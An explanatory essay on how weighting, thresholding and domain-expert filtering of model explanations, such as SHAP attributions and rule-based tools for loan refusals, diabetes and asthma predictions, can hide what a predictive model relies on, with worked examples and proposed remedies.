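# Whether weighting or thresholding a model's explanations by domain knowledge can hide what the model relies on

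## What a model explanation reports and why people edit it

A predictive model is a computer program that turns facts about a case, called features, into an estimate. Banks use such models to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, hospitals to estimate a patient's risk of dying, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. A bank's features might include the applicant's age and the number of payments missed in the past year. A learning algorithm, rather than a developer, uses past cases to derive the rule that turns features into an estimate. The rule can combine hundreds of features in ways that nobody can follow by reading it. People who must act on a single prediction, or who are affected by it, therefore often get an explanation, usually a short list of the features that most influenced the prediction.

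People often change an explanation's list of features before the user sees it. A clinician may decide that one feature deserves more prominence than its score would give it, or a designer may cut everything after the fourth line. The raw explanation is the list as the method computed it, and the displayed explanation is the list after these changes. The changes may be harmless or even helpful, but they may also give the user a false picture of what the model relies on.

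### Attributions and Shapley values

An attribution is the number an explanation method gives a feature to show how much that feature moved one prediction. Suppose a model estimates house prices from floor area and age, and it predicts $280,000 for one house. The attribution method measures from a baseline, here the model's average prediction of $220,000. It divides the $60,000 difference between the features, perhaps assigning $40,000 to the large floor area and $20,000 to the low age.

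If the model only adds up weighted features, each feature's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and the average. At 2,000 dollars per square metre, floor area contributes 40,000 dollars to the prediction for a house 20 square metres larger than average. This shortcut fails in most modern models because the effect of one feature depends on the others. SHAP, the widely used method introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), instead uses a formula from game theory that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's earnings among its players.

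The procedure starts with every feature unknown and the prediction at its baseline. Reveal the features one at a time and record how far the prediction moves as each arrives. Then do the same for every other possible order. A feature's Shapley value is the average of the movements recorded for it. In symbols, for a set $N$ of $d$ features,

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

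Here $S$ is a group of features already revealed, $v(S)$ is the prediction when only those features are known, and the square bracket holds the movement when feature $i$ joins them. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. Whatever the model, the attributions add up to the prediction minus the baseline:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i=f(x)-\text{baseline}$$

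Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature effects, only Shapley values satisfy three properties. The attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The first property matters most to anyone who edits the list, because attributions generally no longer add up to that difference after some are deleted or rescaled.

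The raw list still depends on how someone defines "unknown" and which baseline they choose. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of a model that multiplies two features, $f=x_1x_2$, at the input (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), revealing $x_1$ first leaves the prediction at 0, and revealing $x_2$ then raises it to 1. In the opposite order, $x_1$ raises it to 1, so averaging over both orders gives each feature one half. With a baseline of (1, 0), $x_1$ already has its final value, so $x_2$ gets all the credit. Both answers are correct for their own baselines. The paper also cites a study of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A raw explanation can therefore serve as the reference for an edited one only while the method and baseline stay fixed, and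 it should not be mistaken for the model itself.

### Surrogates and counterfactuals

A surrogate model is a simple model that imitates a complex one and serves as its explanation. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, the best-known method for building a surrogate around a single prediction. LIME makes many variants of the input by switching parts of it off, runs the complex model on each, and fits a short linear formula to the results, giving variants close to the original more influence on the fit. The user sees the weights in that formula. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) compares such approximations with Newtonian physics, which works well for everyday engineering but breaks down at very large and very small scales. An expert who knows the limits can use the approximation safely, but a lay reader may be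 misled by taking it for a description of the model.

A counterfactual explanation is a changed input that would have given a different prediction. A patient whom a model classes as diabetic might learn that it would have classed the same patient with lower blood sugar as healthy. One standard method searches for a changed input $c$ by solving

$$\arg\min_c\max_\lambda\;\lambda\,(f(c)-T)^2+d(c,x)$$

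The squared term pushes the prediction for $c$ toward the target $T$, and $d$ measures how far $c$ is from the real input $x$. Whoever chooses $d$ decides which changes count as small, and so which features appear in the explanation.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately describes what the model does, and plausible to the extent that it fits what its reader already believes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on distinguishing the two, because an explanation can have either quality without the other.

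Ribeiro and colleagues built a text classifier that sorted messages from online discussion groups into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It was right on 94 percent of messages it had not seen in training. LIME's explanation of one prediction listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re" among the leading words, though none of them has anything to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. So the explanation was faithful, and its absurd word list revealed that the classifier had learned quirks of one collection of messages and would fail elsewhere. If an editor had deleted such words as irrelevant and let a few religious terms move up, the new list would have convinced readers and hidden the defect.

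According to Jacovi and Goldberg, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a judge reads it alongside a prediction of reoffending and believes it shows the model's reasoning. The judge cannot detect the problem by inspecting the explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Expert knowledge has the same limit. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that what people know about a subject is independent of the model, so agreement between the two reveals little about how the model works.

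Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Every explanation simplifies, and Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its use. But *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that formal measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite order.

An implausible explanation can also reflect a real pattern in the data. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* describes a model of pneumonia deaths that learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying. Doctors on the project considered asthma a serious risk factor, but they thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals were more likely to admit asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked. According to *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between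 Sites?* (2023), the model predicted survival under usual care, but its users wanted to know who needed care.

Someone can remove the odd line about asthma by editing either the model or the displayed explanation. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes an edit to a pneumonia model that removes the effect of asthma, so that asthmatic patients get an average risk. An explanation of the edited model that leaves asthma out is faithful. If someone instead deletes the line from the explanation and leaves the model alone, asthmatic patients keep their misleadingly low scores, and their doctors no longer see that asthma lowered them.

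### Where domain knowledge enters

Knowledge about the subject can shape an explanation before the method computes anything. A text classifier may use long strings of numbers derived from words, but LIME recodes the input as the presence or absence of each word, because people can read that. For images, it uses patches of similar pixels. A developer might likewise merge several financial measures into one group or turn exact ages into bands. Recoding can make some model behavior impossible to explain. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model labels sepia-toned photographs as retro, no list of patches can explain why. Recoding also limits later checking, because the method never computes attributions for the original features.

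Other designs build domain knowledge into the search for the explanation. LIME picks the simple model $g$ that minimises $\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$, where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ approximates the complex model $f$ near the input, $\pi_x$ defines "near", and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. For text, LIME limits the explanation to $K$ words by making $\Omega$ infinite when $g$ uses more. A designer can add another term that rewards agreement with what the user knows, and the search will then sacrifice some accuracy in approximating $f$ to increase that agreement. A designer can also build knowledge into the distance $d$ in a counterfactual search, where a large penalty on changing one feature makes the search favour changes to others.

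The simplest edits are made after the attributions are calculated. A relevance weight, set from domain knowledge, multiplies an attribution before ranking, so a feature with attribution $\phi_i$ and weight $r_i$ is ranked by $r_i\phi_i$. This can move a minor feature above a major one. A display threshold hides features whose attributions fall below a cut-off, or keeps only a fixed number of features. When applied to the raw attributions, it drops the smallest and leaves the order of the rest unchanged. A filter removes named features whatever the size of their attributions, so it can remove the largest. Because all these edits come after the calculation, someone can keep the raw explanation for a checker to use.

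### The case for editing

A complete explanation of a prediction is often useless. Ribeiro and colleagues observe that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute significantly to a prediction, no user can be expected to understand it, even if they can inspect every weight. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and concludes that people rarely if ever expect the complete cause of an event. They pick one or two causes from a sometimes infinite number as the explanation. Mittelstadt and colleagues apply this to machine learning, arguing that a feature's relevance depends on the reader's interests and expectations as well as its "statistical weight" in the prediction. On this view, a list ranked purely by attribution size may be a poor explanation, and somebody who knows the subject and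 the reader could improve it.

But Miller adds that cognitive biases influence the selection. Mittelstadt and colleagues, drawing on earlier work on explanation, note that an explanation does not inform people if it tells them only what they already believed. This counts against the most tempting edit, which is to keep the features an expert expected and drop the surprising ones.

Some users have suggested cut-offs, though the evidence is thin. Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *EUCA*, interviewed 32 people without technical training in AI about four imagined tasks, including pricing a house and checking one's risk of diabetes, and had them sort cards that showed different forms of explanation. All of them understood feature attributions intuitively. A few suggested letting users set a threshold and hiding every feature below it, which one participant said would "reduce the cognitive load".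 Users who set the threshold themselves know that the list is partial, unlike users whose list someone else has shortened without notice.

Whether it is harmless to leave something out of an explanation can also depend on where people use the model. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, give the example of an animal recogniser, for which an explanation that ignores marsupials might be adequate in North America but not in Australia.

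*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) goes much further, putting plausibility in the user's context ahead of strict correspondence to the algorithm, partly because the users in its study never asked how the algorithm worked. But one AI expert it quotes warned that a false explanation may be "more fatal" in critical medical uses. Users' lack of questions about the mechanism is a weak reason to give them a wrong account of it, particularly if they then rely on that account.

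### Two claims a list can carry

A list of features can be meant to show what mattered most to the model or what is most useful for the reader to know. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, trace the difference to two ideas of what a person is owed after an automated decision. One is that the person deserves to know which factors dominated the decision, and the other is that the person needs to know how to get a better result next time. A feature that nobody can change may belong at the top of a list of dominant factors but be useless as advice. Barocas and colleagues warn that explanations built around the easiest changes might conceal that a decision largely depended on a characteristic such as race, and leave people believing that the outcome had been under their control. They add that whoever chooses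 what to disclose gains power over the person who receives the explanation, and may use that power in their own interest.

Readers do not always distinguish the two meanings. In the interviews by Jin and colleagues, one participant saw that body weight had a larger attribution than exercise in a diabetes prediction and decided to work on diet rather than go to the gym every day, taking a statement about the model as health advice. The opposite mistake, which makes editing dangerous, is to take a list that somebody has selected for usefulness as a report of what drove the prediction. A list that omits an applicant's age may mislead nobody under the heading "what you could change", but it is misleading under "why the model refused you" if age had the largest attribution. Whether an edit hides what a model relies on therefore depends both on which features it removed or moved and on what the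 reader believes the list to be.

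## One loan refusal explained with and without weights and thresholds

An imaginary bank uses a model to estimate the risk that an applicant will fail to repay. The baseline is the average risk, 0.20, and the bank refuses anyone who scores 0.40 or above. It refuses a loan to one applicant who scores 0.62. The applicant's postcode adds 0.15 to the estimated risk, missed payments add 0.09, the ratio of debt to income adds 0.06 and income itself adds 0.03. The model's other six features are yes-or-no indicators of shopping categories, such as whether the applicant buys from discount stores, and each adds 0.015. The ten attributions sum to 0.42, the difference between the baseline and the applicant's score.

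The model computes risk as a sum of ten separate effects, and SHAP, with the average applicant as its baseline, returns exactly those effects. This makes the example easier than most real ones, but it also means that the raw list is correct, so any error in the displayed list comes from the editing.

### Weighting

Suppose a credit officer thinks that postcode and shopping habits are weak predictors of an applicant's creditworthiness. The officer gives the seven features that record them a relevance weight of 0.1 and leaves the others at 1.

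| Feature | Raw attribution | Raw share | Weight | Weighted value | Share after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | 0.15 | 36% | 0.1 | 0.015 | 7% |
| Missed payments | 0.09 | 21% | 1 | 0.09 | 44% |
| Debt ratio | 0.06 | 14% | 1 | 0.06 | 29% |
| Income | 0.03 | 7% | 1 | 0.03 | 15% |
| Each of six shopping indicators | 0.015 | 3.6% | 0.1 | 0.0015 | 0.7% |
| Total | 0.42 | 100% | | 0.204 | 100% |

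Postcode falls from first place to fourth. Missed payments move to first, and their share rises from 21 to 44 percent, although the officer didn't change their weight. The increase comes entirely from rescaling, which divides each weighted value by their total, now 0.204 instead of 0.42. Rescaling also makes the percentages sum to 100, which hides the reduction in the total. Without it, a reader who knew the baseline and the prediction could add the weighted values to the baseline, get 0.404 instead of the predicted 0.62, and suspect that something was missing.

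The general rule for when weights change the order is short. Take two features with attributions $\phi_i>\phi_j>0$ and positive weights $w_i$ and $w_j$. Feature $j$ overtakes feature $i$ when $w_j\phi_j>w_i\phi_i$, and dividing both sides by $w_i\phi_j$ gives

$$\frac{w_j}{w_i}>\frac{\phi_i}{\phi_j}$$

Postcode's attribution is 1.67 times that of missed payments and five times that of income, but their weights are ten times postcode's, so both rank above it after weighting. Much milder weights would also have changed the top of the list. With the other weights at 1, missed payments rank above postcode when postcode's weight is below 0.6, the debt ratio when it is below 0.4, and income when it is below 0.2.

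The rule also limits how much a given set of weights can change the ranking of features. If every weight lies between 0.8 and 1.25, the largest possible ratio between two weights is about 1.56, so no feature can overtake another whose attribution is more than 1.56 times its own. In the loan example, postcode would stay first, but missed payments and the debt ratio could still change places because their attributions differ by a factor of only 1.5. Anyone who knows the range of the weights can calculate this limit without seeing any explanations.

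Some proposed methods for explaining credit decisions give certain features a weight of zero. In the United States, lenders must give refused applicants the principal reasons, and they typically list the features with the highest attributions. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, tested a variant of SHAP that sets the attribution of every feature an applicant cannot change, such as age, to zero and then lists the top four remaining features. In one of their three lending datasets, this zero weight filtered out 27 of the 36 features.

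The variant was meant to give applicants something to act on, but it did this only modestly better than plain SHAP. Cheon and colleagues called a feature responsive if changing it alone could win approval. For a logistic regression on a dataset of home-equity credit lines, the share of lists with at least one responsive feature rose from 22.7 percent with plain SHAP to 29.7 percent with the variant. Another 22.2 percent of refused applicants could not have reversed the decision through any change open to them, yet they too received a list of changeable features. Weighting an explanation for usefulness can therefore keep it from reporting what drove the decision without giving the applicant much useful advice.

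A change of baseline can also change the order of the reasons, so a changed order does not prove that someone applied weights. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated an applicant who had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53 percent of the available revolving credit. They used the same model to compare this applicant with two groups. Delinquency contributed most to the gap in scores when the group was a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, but revolving credit use contributed most when the group was passing applicants with more similar delinquency histories.

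### Thresholding

A display threshold of 5 percent, applied to the raw list without weights, removes all six shopping indicators because each has only 3.6 percent of the total. Together they account for 21 percent, the same share as missed payments, the second item on the list. The applicant sees postcode, missed payments, debt ratio and income, and has no way of knowing that shopping habits mattered.

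Thresholding can hide a much larger share of the prediction. If each hidden feature has a share below the threshold $t$, then $m$ hidden features together have a share below $mt$. This limit grows with $m$, so a threshold can hide any share that the model spreads over enough features. If a model uses 25 features at 4 percent each, a 5 percent threshold removes all of them from the explanation, even though they account for the whole prediction.

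These settings are realistic. EvalML, a machine-learning library from the software company Alteryx, has a function that summarises a model in a sentence. Alteryx's *Source code for evalml.model_understanding.feature_explanations* shows that the function rescales the positive importances to sum to 1, then by default keeps the first five features and drops any below 5 percent. It describes features with at least 20 percent as heavy influences and the rest as lesser ones. The summary covers the whole model, not one prediction, but the same rule can be applied to the loan. From the raw loan list, it would name postcode and missed payments as heavy influences and the debt ratio and income as lesser ones, without mentioning the missing 21 percent. From the weighted list, it would put postcode among the lesser influences.

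If no feature passes the cut, EvalML reports that the output "is not strongly influenced by any single feature" and suggests lowering the threshold. Readers get no such warning when the list is merely incomplete. A sample sentence in Alteryx's *Model Understanding* lists five measurements that "somewhat" influence a classifier. Under the default cut-offs, each has between 5 and 20 percent of the total importance, so together they could account for anywhere from a quarter of it to nearly all of it. Other software cuts far less. H2O.ai's documentation page *Explainer (Recipes) Expert Settings* gives defaults of 50 features and a minimum relative importance of 0.003 for the company's automatic model reports.

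Credit models are especially prone to this problem because they often include the same fact several times. Budzik and Kamkar (2021) note in *Systems and Methods for Generating Model Output Explanation Information*, a patent application from the credit-software company ZestFinance, that such models can include several thousand features. Each of the three American credit bureaus may supply its own bankruptcy count under a different name. If bankruptcies should get 12 percent of the total and the method divides this evenly among the three versions, each gets 4 percent, and a 5 percent threshold removes all three from the explanation.

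Shapley values divide credit this way. In an example by Sudjianto and Burakov, two identical indicators of one delinquency each get half the credit, because an indicator adds information only when it is added before the other. A method that measures only what a feature adds once all the others are known gives both indicators zero, so any threshold above zero removes the delinquency from the explanation.

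Grouping related features before applying the threshold solves the problem in the loan example. The six shopping indicators become one feature, "shopping habits", with an attribution of 0.09, tied for second with missed payments. The online lender Upstart describes a similar step in *How AI generates more accurate and explainable Adverse Action Notices*. The company adds up the SHAP values of similar features, such as counts of recent credit inquiries, and ranks the totals to find reasons for a refusal.

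The order of thresholding and grouping matters. In one version of Budzik and Kamkar's procedure, the software compares each feature's contribution with a threshold, then looks up the group containing the features that passed. Six small indicators would all fall below the threshold, so the software would never look up their group. The patent application also describes an alternative that compares a whole group's influence with a threshold, which would catch them.

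Adding up attributions gives the right total for a group only because the loan model is additive. In a model that multiplies three features, each with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, every feature gets a Shapley value of one third, so any two sum to two thirds. But if the method treats those two as a single feature from the start, the pair and the third feature get one half each. *groupShapley* (2021) describes a method that computes values for groups directly. It suits a categorical feature such as housing status, which a developer may have split into yes-or-no columns for owning, renting and other arrangements.

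### Displayed share

Editors can combine weights with a limit on length. If the bank shows the top three features of the weighted list, the applicant sees missed payments, debt ratio and income. Their raw attributions sum to 0.18, which is 43 percent of 0.42. The top three features of the raw list would have covered 71 percent. Adding the three displayed attributions to the baseline gives a risk of 0.38, at which the bank would have approved the loan.

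The 43 percent is the displayed share. If $K$ is the set of features that the user sees,

$$D=\frac{\sum_{i\in K}|\phi_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{d}|\phi_i|}$$

This formula must use the raw attributions. In the table above, the rescaled shares of the same three features sum to 88 percent, so a bank that used weighted values would report twice the true coverage. The error grows as the weights discount the hidden features more heavily, because those features then count for less in the total.

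Weights can also make a percentage threshold remove the most influential feature. Postcode has the largest raw attribution. At a weight of 0.1, it still has 7 percent of the weighted total and passes a 5 percent threshold. At 0.05, it has less than 4 percent and is removed. The threshold looks like a routine way to remove trivial features, so readers can't tell from it that postcode's share is small because someone chose a low weight.

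Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, measured displayed share in a real system. They trained a model on public data about consumer loans, computed attributions for 100 applicants over 17 features, and passed the top four to a language model that wrote the explanation. On average those four carried 72.3 percent of an applicant's total attribution, so the system discarded more than a quarter before the explanation was written. The typical applicant needed six features to reach 80 percent. People who choose the length of a list by feel can easily overestimate how much it covers. An earlier draft of the paper put the share of the model's top five features overall at almost 75 percent, but the recalculated figure was 67.4 percent.

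An explanation with a high displayed share can still mislead. In Pratama and Tseng's model, the record of an earlier default ranked sixteenth of the 17 features, so any short list would omit it and lose almost nothing in displayed share. But the model relied heavily on a loan grade that partly reflected the applicant's credit history, and the displayed share measures only coverage of the model's direct inputs, not what shaped them. Pratama and Tseng conclude that a refusal notice that omits prior defaults might be accurate about the model and still mislead the applicant about the decision.

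The absolute values in the formula matter when some features lower the risk. Suppose the loan model has two more features: recent credit applications, which raise this applicant's risk by 0.12, and long employment, which lowers it by 0.12. The prediction stays at 0.62. If the bank displays only the original ten features, signed numbers give a displayed share of 0.42 divided by 0.42, or 100 percent, and the list looks complete. With absolute values, the total is 0.66 and the displayed share is 64 percent. If long employment were the only new feature, the prediction would be 0.50, and the signed calculation would give an impossible 140 percent.

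*Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) uses absolute values in the same way to define each feature's fraction of an explanation. It then measures how widely the explanation is spread across features by calculating the entropy of these fractions, $-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$, where $p_i$ is the fraction for feature $i$. The entropy is zero when one feature makes up the whole explanation and highest when all features have equal fractions. It is about 1.9 for the original ten loan features and 3.2 for the model with 25 equal ones. A designer could calculate the entropy before choosing a cut-off, since a short list of features covers little of the explanation when the entropy is high.

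### Edits that do not mislead

A short list of features can avoid misleading readers if it includes a line for everything it leaves out. The standard chart for a single SHAP explanation, the *waterfall plot*, does this. It draws a bar for each feature, with the bars running from the baseline to the prediction, and shows at most ten rows by default. When a model has more features than the limit, the chart combines the smallest contributions into one final bar. With the limit set to five, a chart of the loan refusal would show the four main features and a bar for "6 other features" at 0.09. The reader would see that the unnamed features together mattered as much as missed payments, and could ask what they were.

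The line for the remainder also has to account for signs. The plotting code in shapiq, another library for Shapley values, calculates the final bar as the net effect of the features it combines. Here, recent credit applications and long employment would cancel out, leaving a bar of zero length. The chart can avoid this by showing separate totals for the hidden features that raised the risk and those that lowered it. It would then show 0.12 in each direction.

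If an expert has good reasons to reorder the features, the bank can print the raw values next to the weighted ones. The applicant would still read about missed payments first, but would also see that postcode added 0.15, more than any other feature, and that the bank gave it a weight of 0.1. Showing the raw values only after a click is a weaker option. Jin and colleagues suggest that designers might show only the ranking and let users open the detailed scores on demand, but one of their participants, who liked the idea of clicking on a feature to open another chart, added, "I don't think everyone is going to click it".

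The heading "Selected for relevance" is also ambiguous, because a reader may take it to mean relevance to the model. A clearer heading would be "Reasons our credit staff consider most useful to you, covering 43 percent of the effects on your score", followed by a note that postcode had the largest effect.

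## Diabetes and asthma tools that remove rules clinicians find implausible

In the loan example, the bank could print the raw attributions beside the edited list because a method had computed them from the model. Some medical tools have no raw attributions to print because they explain a model's predictions with rules found in patient records. A clinician screens those rules for plausibility before anyone uses them.

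### How the diabetes tool works

Luo (2016), in *Automatically explaining machine learning prediction results*, tried this approach on type 2 diabetes. The method uses two models. One makes the predictions and can be as complex as its developers like. The other is a set of association rules, which explain the predictions but play no part in making them.

An association rule links a combination of conditions to an outcome. One rule in the diabetes tool links a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes within the next year to a body mass index of 35 or more and a prescription in the past three years for an ACE inhibitor, a drug for high blood pressure and heart failure. A rule's confidence is the share of patients meeting its conditions who had the outcome. Its support is the share of all patients who both met the conditions and had the outcome. Luo required a confidence of at least 50 percent, a support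 of at least 1 percent and no more than four conditions.

The data came from a public prediction competition and covered 9,948 patients, of whom 1,904 (19 percent) received the diagnosis the following year. The predictor was the competition's winning model, a combination of eight boosted regression trees and four random forests. Luo trained the predictor and mined the rules on the same 80 percent of patients, then tested both on the rest.

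The software first found 178,814 rules, using only features that the predictor also used. It dropped a rule if a version with fewer conditions had higher confidence, which left 16,193. It then dropped a rule if the shorter version's confidence was lower by no more than 10 percentage points, which left 2,601. Next, a diabetes specialist marked the values of each feature that could be related to diabetes in a clinically meaningful way, and the software deleted every rule that contained any other value. The specialist's judgment thus removed 84 percent of the 2,601 rules, leaving 415.

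The specialist then read the 415 rules to remove any that made little clinical sense, but found none. Luo attributes this mainly to the earlier filter. Two other doctors independently judged 97.8 and 98.3 percent of the rules clinically meaningful. Because the filter had already selected the rules for plausibility, these figures would probably have been high whatever the predictor relied on.

The designer also attaches interventions to rules, such as a weight-loss program for obese patients. A rule with at least one intervention counts as actionable, and 283 of the 415 rules met this standard. When the predictor flags a patient as likely to develop diabetes, the tool finds all the rules whose conditions the patient meets. It puts actionable rules first, and a designer can omit the others. By default the user sees only a few rules, such as three or five, which the tool picks to overlap as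 little as possible. The user can ask for the rest. An alternative version applies relevance weights to rules instead of to attributions. The designer weights each category of actionable condition by clinical importance, and the tool picks the rules with the largest total weights.

The tool found at least one rule for 87.4 percent of the patients whom the predictor had correctly flagged. Omitting rules that had no intervention lowered this only to 86.1 percent. Patients with an explanation matched 41.7 rules on average, but these contained only 3.5 different actionable conditions because many rules were near copies of one another.

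### Asthma and the three-rule limit

Three later papers applied the method to predictions of which asthma patients would need emergency or inpatient care within a year. *Automatically Explaining Machine Learning Prediction Results on Asthma Hospital Visits* (Luo, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) used data from Intermountain Healthcare, which serves Utah and Idaho. *Generalizability of an Automatic Explanation Method for Machine Learning Prediction Results* (Luo, Nau and colleagues, 2021) used data from Kaiser Permanente Southern California. *Ranking Rule-Based Automatic Explanations for Machine Learning Predictions on Asthma Hospital Encounters* (Zhang and Luo, 2021) used data from the University of Washington's hospitals and clinics. Each asthma record in the table describes one patient in one year.

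| Data | Records | Correctly flagged patients with at least one rule | Average number of rules for such a patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes competition | 9,948 | 87.4% | 42 |
| Intermountain | 334,564 | 391 of 436 (89.7%) | 974 |
| Kaiser | 987,506 | 2,204 of 2,259 (97.6%) | 1,516 |
| University of Washington | 82,888 | 134 of 153 (87.6%) | over 5,000 |

The high figure for Kaiser partly reflects looser standards. Because hospital visits were harder to predict there, Luo and colleagues lowered the minimum confidence for a rule from the 50 percent used at Intermountain to 25 percent, so that most correctly flagged patients would still get a rule. That is far above the 2 percent of Kaiser records that were followed by a hospital visit, but it still means that as many as three quarters of the patients who met a rule's conditions had no such visit.

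With thousands of rules for one patient, somebody has to decide which come first. Zhang and Luo rank them by a score, which with their default weights is

$$\text{score}=C+S-N+50D+100A$$

Here $C$ is the rule's confidence, $S$ reflects the share of patients with hospital visits that the rule covers, and $N$ is its number of conditions. The software rescales all three to run from 0 to 1 across the patient's own rules. $A$ is 1 for an actionable rule and 0 otherwise. $D$ measures novelty. It is the average of $e^{-5t}$ over the rule's conditions, where $t$ is the number of times a condition has appeared in higher-ranked rules.

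The weights make novelty far more important than accuracy. A condition that has already appeared once counts as 0.007 instead of 1. One repetition in a rule with five conditions lowers the score by about 9.9 points, and in a shorter rule it lowers the score by more. Confidence, coverage and length together can change the score by at most 3 points. If two rules are both actionable, one with entirely new conditions will always score higher than one that repeats a condition, however much more accurate the second is. The score does not depend on whether the predictor used the conditions.

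The tool shows the top three rules by default, and the user can scroll or click for more. Zhang and Luo limit the number of rules because only a few long ones fit on a screen. They reject a score cut-off because scores are distributed differently for different patients, so no single value would suit everyone. They compare this to Google showing ten results per page regardless of score. Their reasoning is sound, and a fixed number can never hide every rule, whereas a percentage threshold can hide every feature. But the limit only affects how much the user reads and doesn't show whether the rules describe the model.

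### Two gaps between the rules and the predictor

The rules in these tools come from what happened to patients, not from the predictor's outputs as a surrogate's would. The tool takes little from the predictor except its decision to flag a patient and its choice of features, which in the asthma work were the 50 it ranked as most important. Zhang and Luo state that a flagged patient gets the same explanations whichever model made the prediction. A hospital could replace its predictor with one that used the same features in a completely different way, and patients flagged by both would still get the same explanations.

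In the Kaiser results, meeting a rule's conditions was clearly not enough to make the predictor flag a patient. Of the 4,353 patients in the test year who went on to have a hospital visit, the predictor flagged 2,259 and missed 2,094. Luo and colleagues found that 2,943 of the 4,353 met the conditions of at least one rule, including 2,204 of those flagged and 739 of those missed. So about 35 percent of the missed patients met conditions that the tool would have presented as the reason for a flag if the predictor had flagged them. Some of them may have scored just below the cut-off, since the predictor flags only the riskiest 10 percent. Developers could narrow the gap between the rules and the predictor by mining the rules from the predictor's outputs instead of the patients' outcomes, which would make the rules a surrogate for the predictor.

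The clinician's filter creates a second gap. Suppose one clinic in the diabetes data often leaves the smoking field blank and also treats many people who are about to be diagnosed. Blank fields would then correlate with diabetes, and the software might find a rule containing a blank field. The specialist would see no clinical meaning in a blank field and exclude it, but the predictor, trained on the same records, could still use it. The deleted rule would not prove that the predictor relied on the blank field, because the rule came from the data, but it would give a developer a reason to check, as the word "Posting" did for the text classifier that sorted messages about religion. Luo gives five examples of rules that survived the filter, but none of the 2,186 that it removed.

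The filter removed a much smaller share of the asthma rules, 6 percent at Intermountain and 24 percent at Kaiser. It also kept some rules that a hospital might find awkward. Several of the rules that Zhang and Luo show for individual patients include the patient's race, and the filter kept them because clinicians know that asthma outcomes differ between racial groups. Because the filter removes what a clinician finds implausible, it is most likely to hide a pattern that nobody expected.

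The asthma tools also explain only predictions of bad outcomes, and the clinician marks feature values that could raise the risk of such an outcome. The pneumonia model's low scores for asthmatic patients would go unnoticed in such a tool, because it does not explain low scores.

### Whether a clinician needs to know

Zhang and Luo reply to the first gap that the user is often a busy clinician with little background in machine learning, who sees only the prediction and may not know which model made it. In their view, it "does not matter" whether the explanations match the model's inner workings, as long as they help the clinician understand the prediction for that patient.

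Their examples show that the rules can be useful. One patient had 740 prescriptions in 2018, 153 of them for asthma drugs. The top rules picked out this heavy use, which a clinician would otherwise have had to find by counting prescriptions by hand. For two other patients, the rules showed many emergency visits for asthma but no outpatient visits. Both turned out to be homeless, and a clinician who noticed the pattern could have considered social support as well as drugs.

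But all of these benefits come from summarizing the patient's record, so they would remain if the tool presented the rules as "patterns among past patients with similar records" and made no claim to explain the prediction. Luo originally made a broader case for the method, arguing that clinicians need to know the reasons for a prediction to trust it, and that a clinician sued for malpractice would have to use that understanding to defend decisions in court. A rule that would stay the same under a different predictor cannot serve either purpose well.

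Trust is a practical problem here because most flags are wrong. The University of Washington predictor flagged 1,464 patients in the test year, and only 153 of them, about 10 percent, had a hospital visit for asthma in the following 12 months. The published figures for how many patients receive an explanation count only those flagged correctly. Patients flagged in error can also meet a rule's conditions, since up to half of the past patients who met them had no visit. The clinician may then read a sensible reason next to a wrong prediction, with no sign in the rule of the error.

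Requesting more rules helps with the limit of three, but it cannot restore the rules the clinician's filter deleted, because the filter ran before the tool was used on any patient. Even reading all 5,000 rules would not show a clinician which features the predictor had relied on.

### What clinicians ask for

*A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations* (Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser, 2020) describes three focus groups in which 21 nurses and doctors from a children's intensive care unit discussed designs that used SHAP to explain a model's estimates of the risk of death. Nurses wanted minimal displays with information they could act on, while doctors preferred interactive ones that let them explore. Both groups thought less of the model when a prediction rested on a counterintuitive risk factor.

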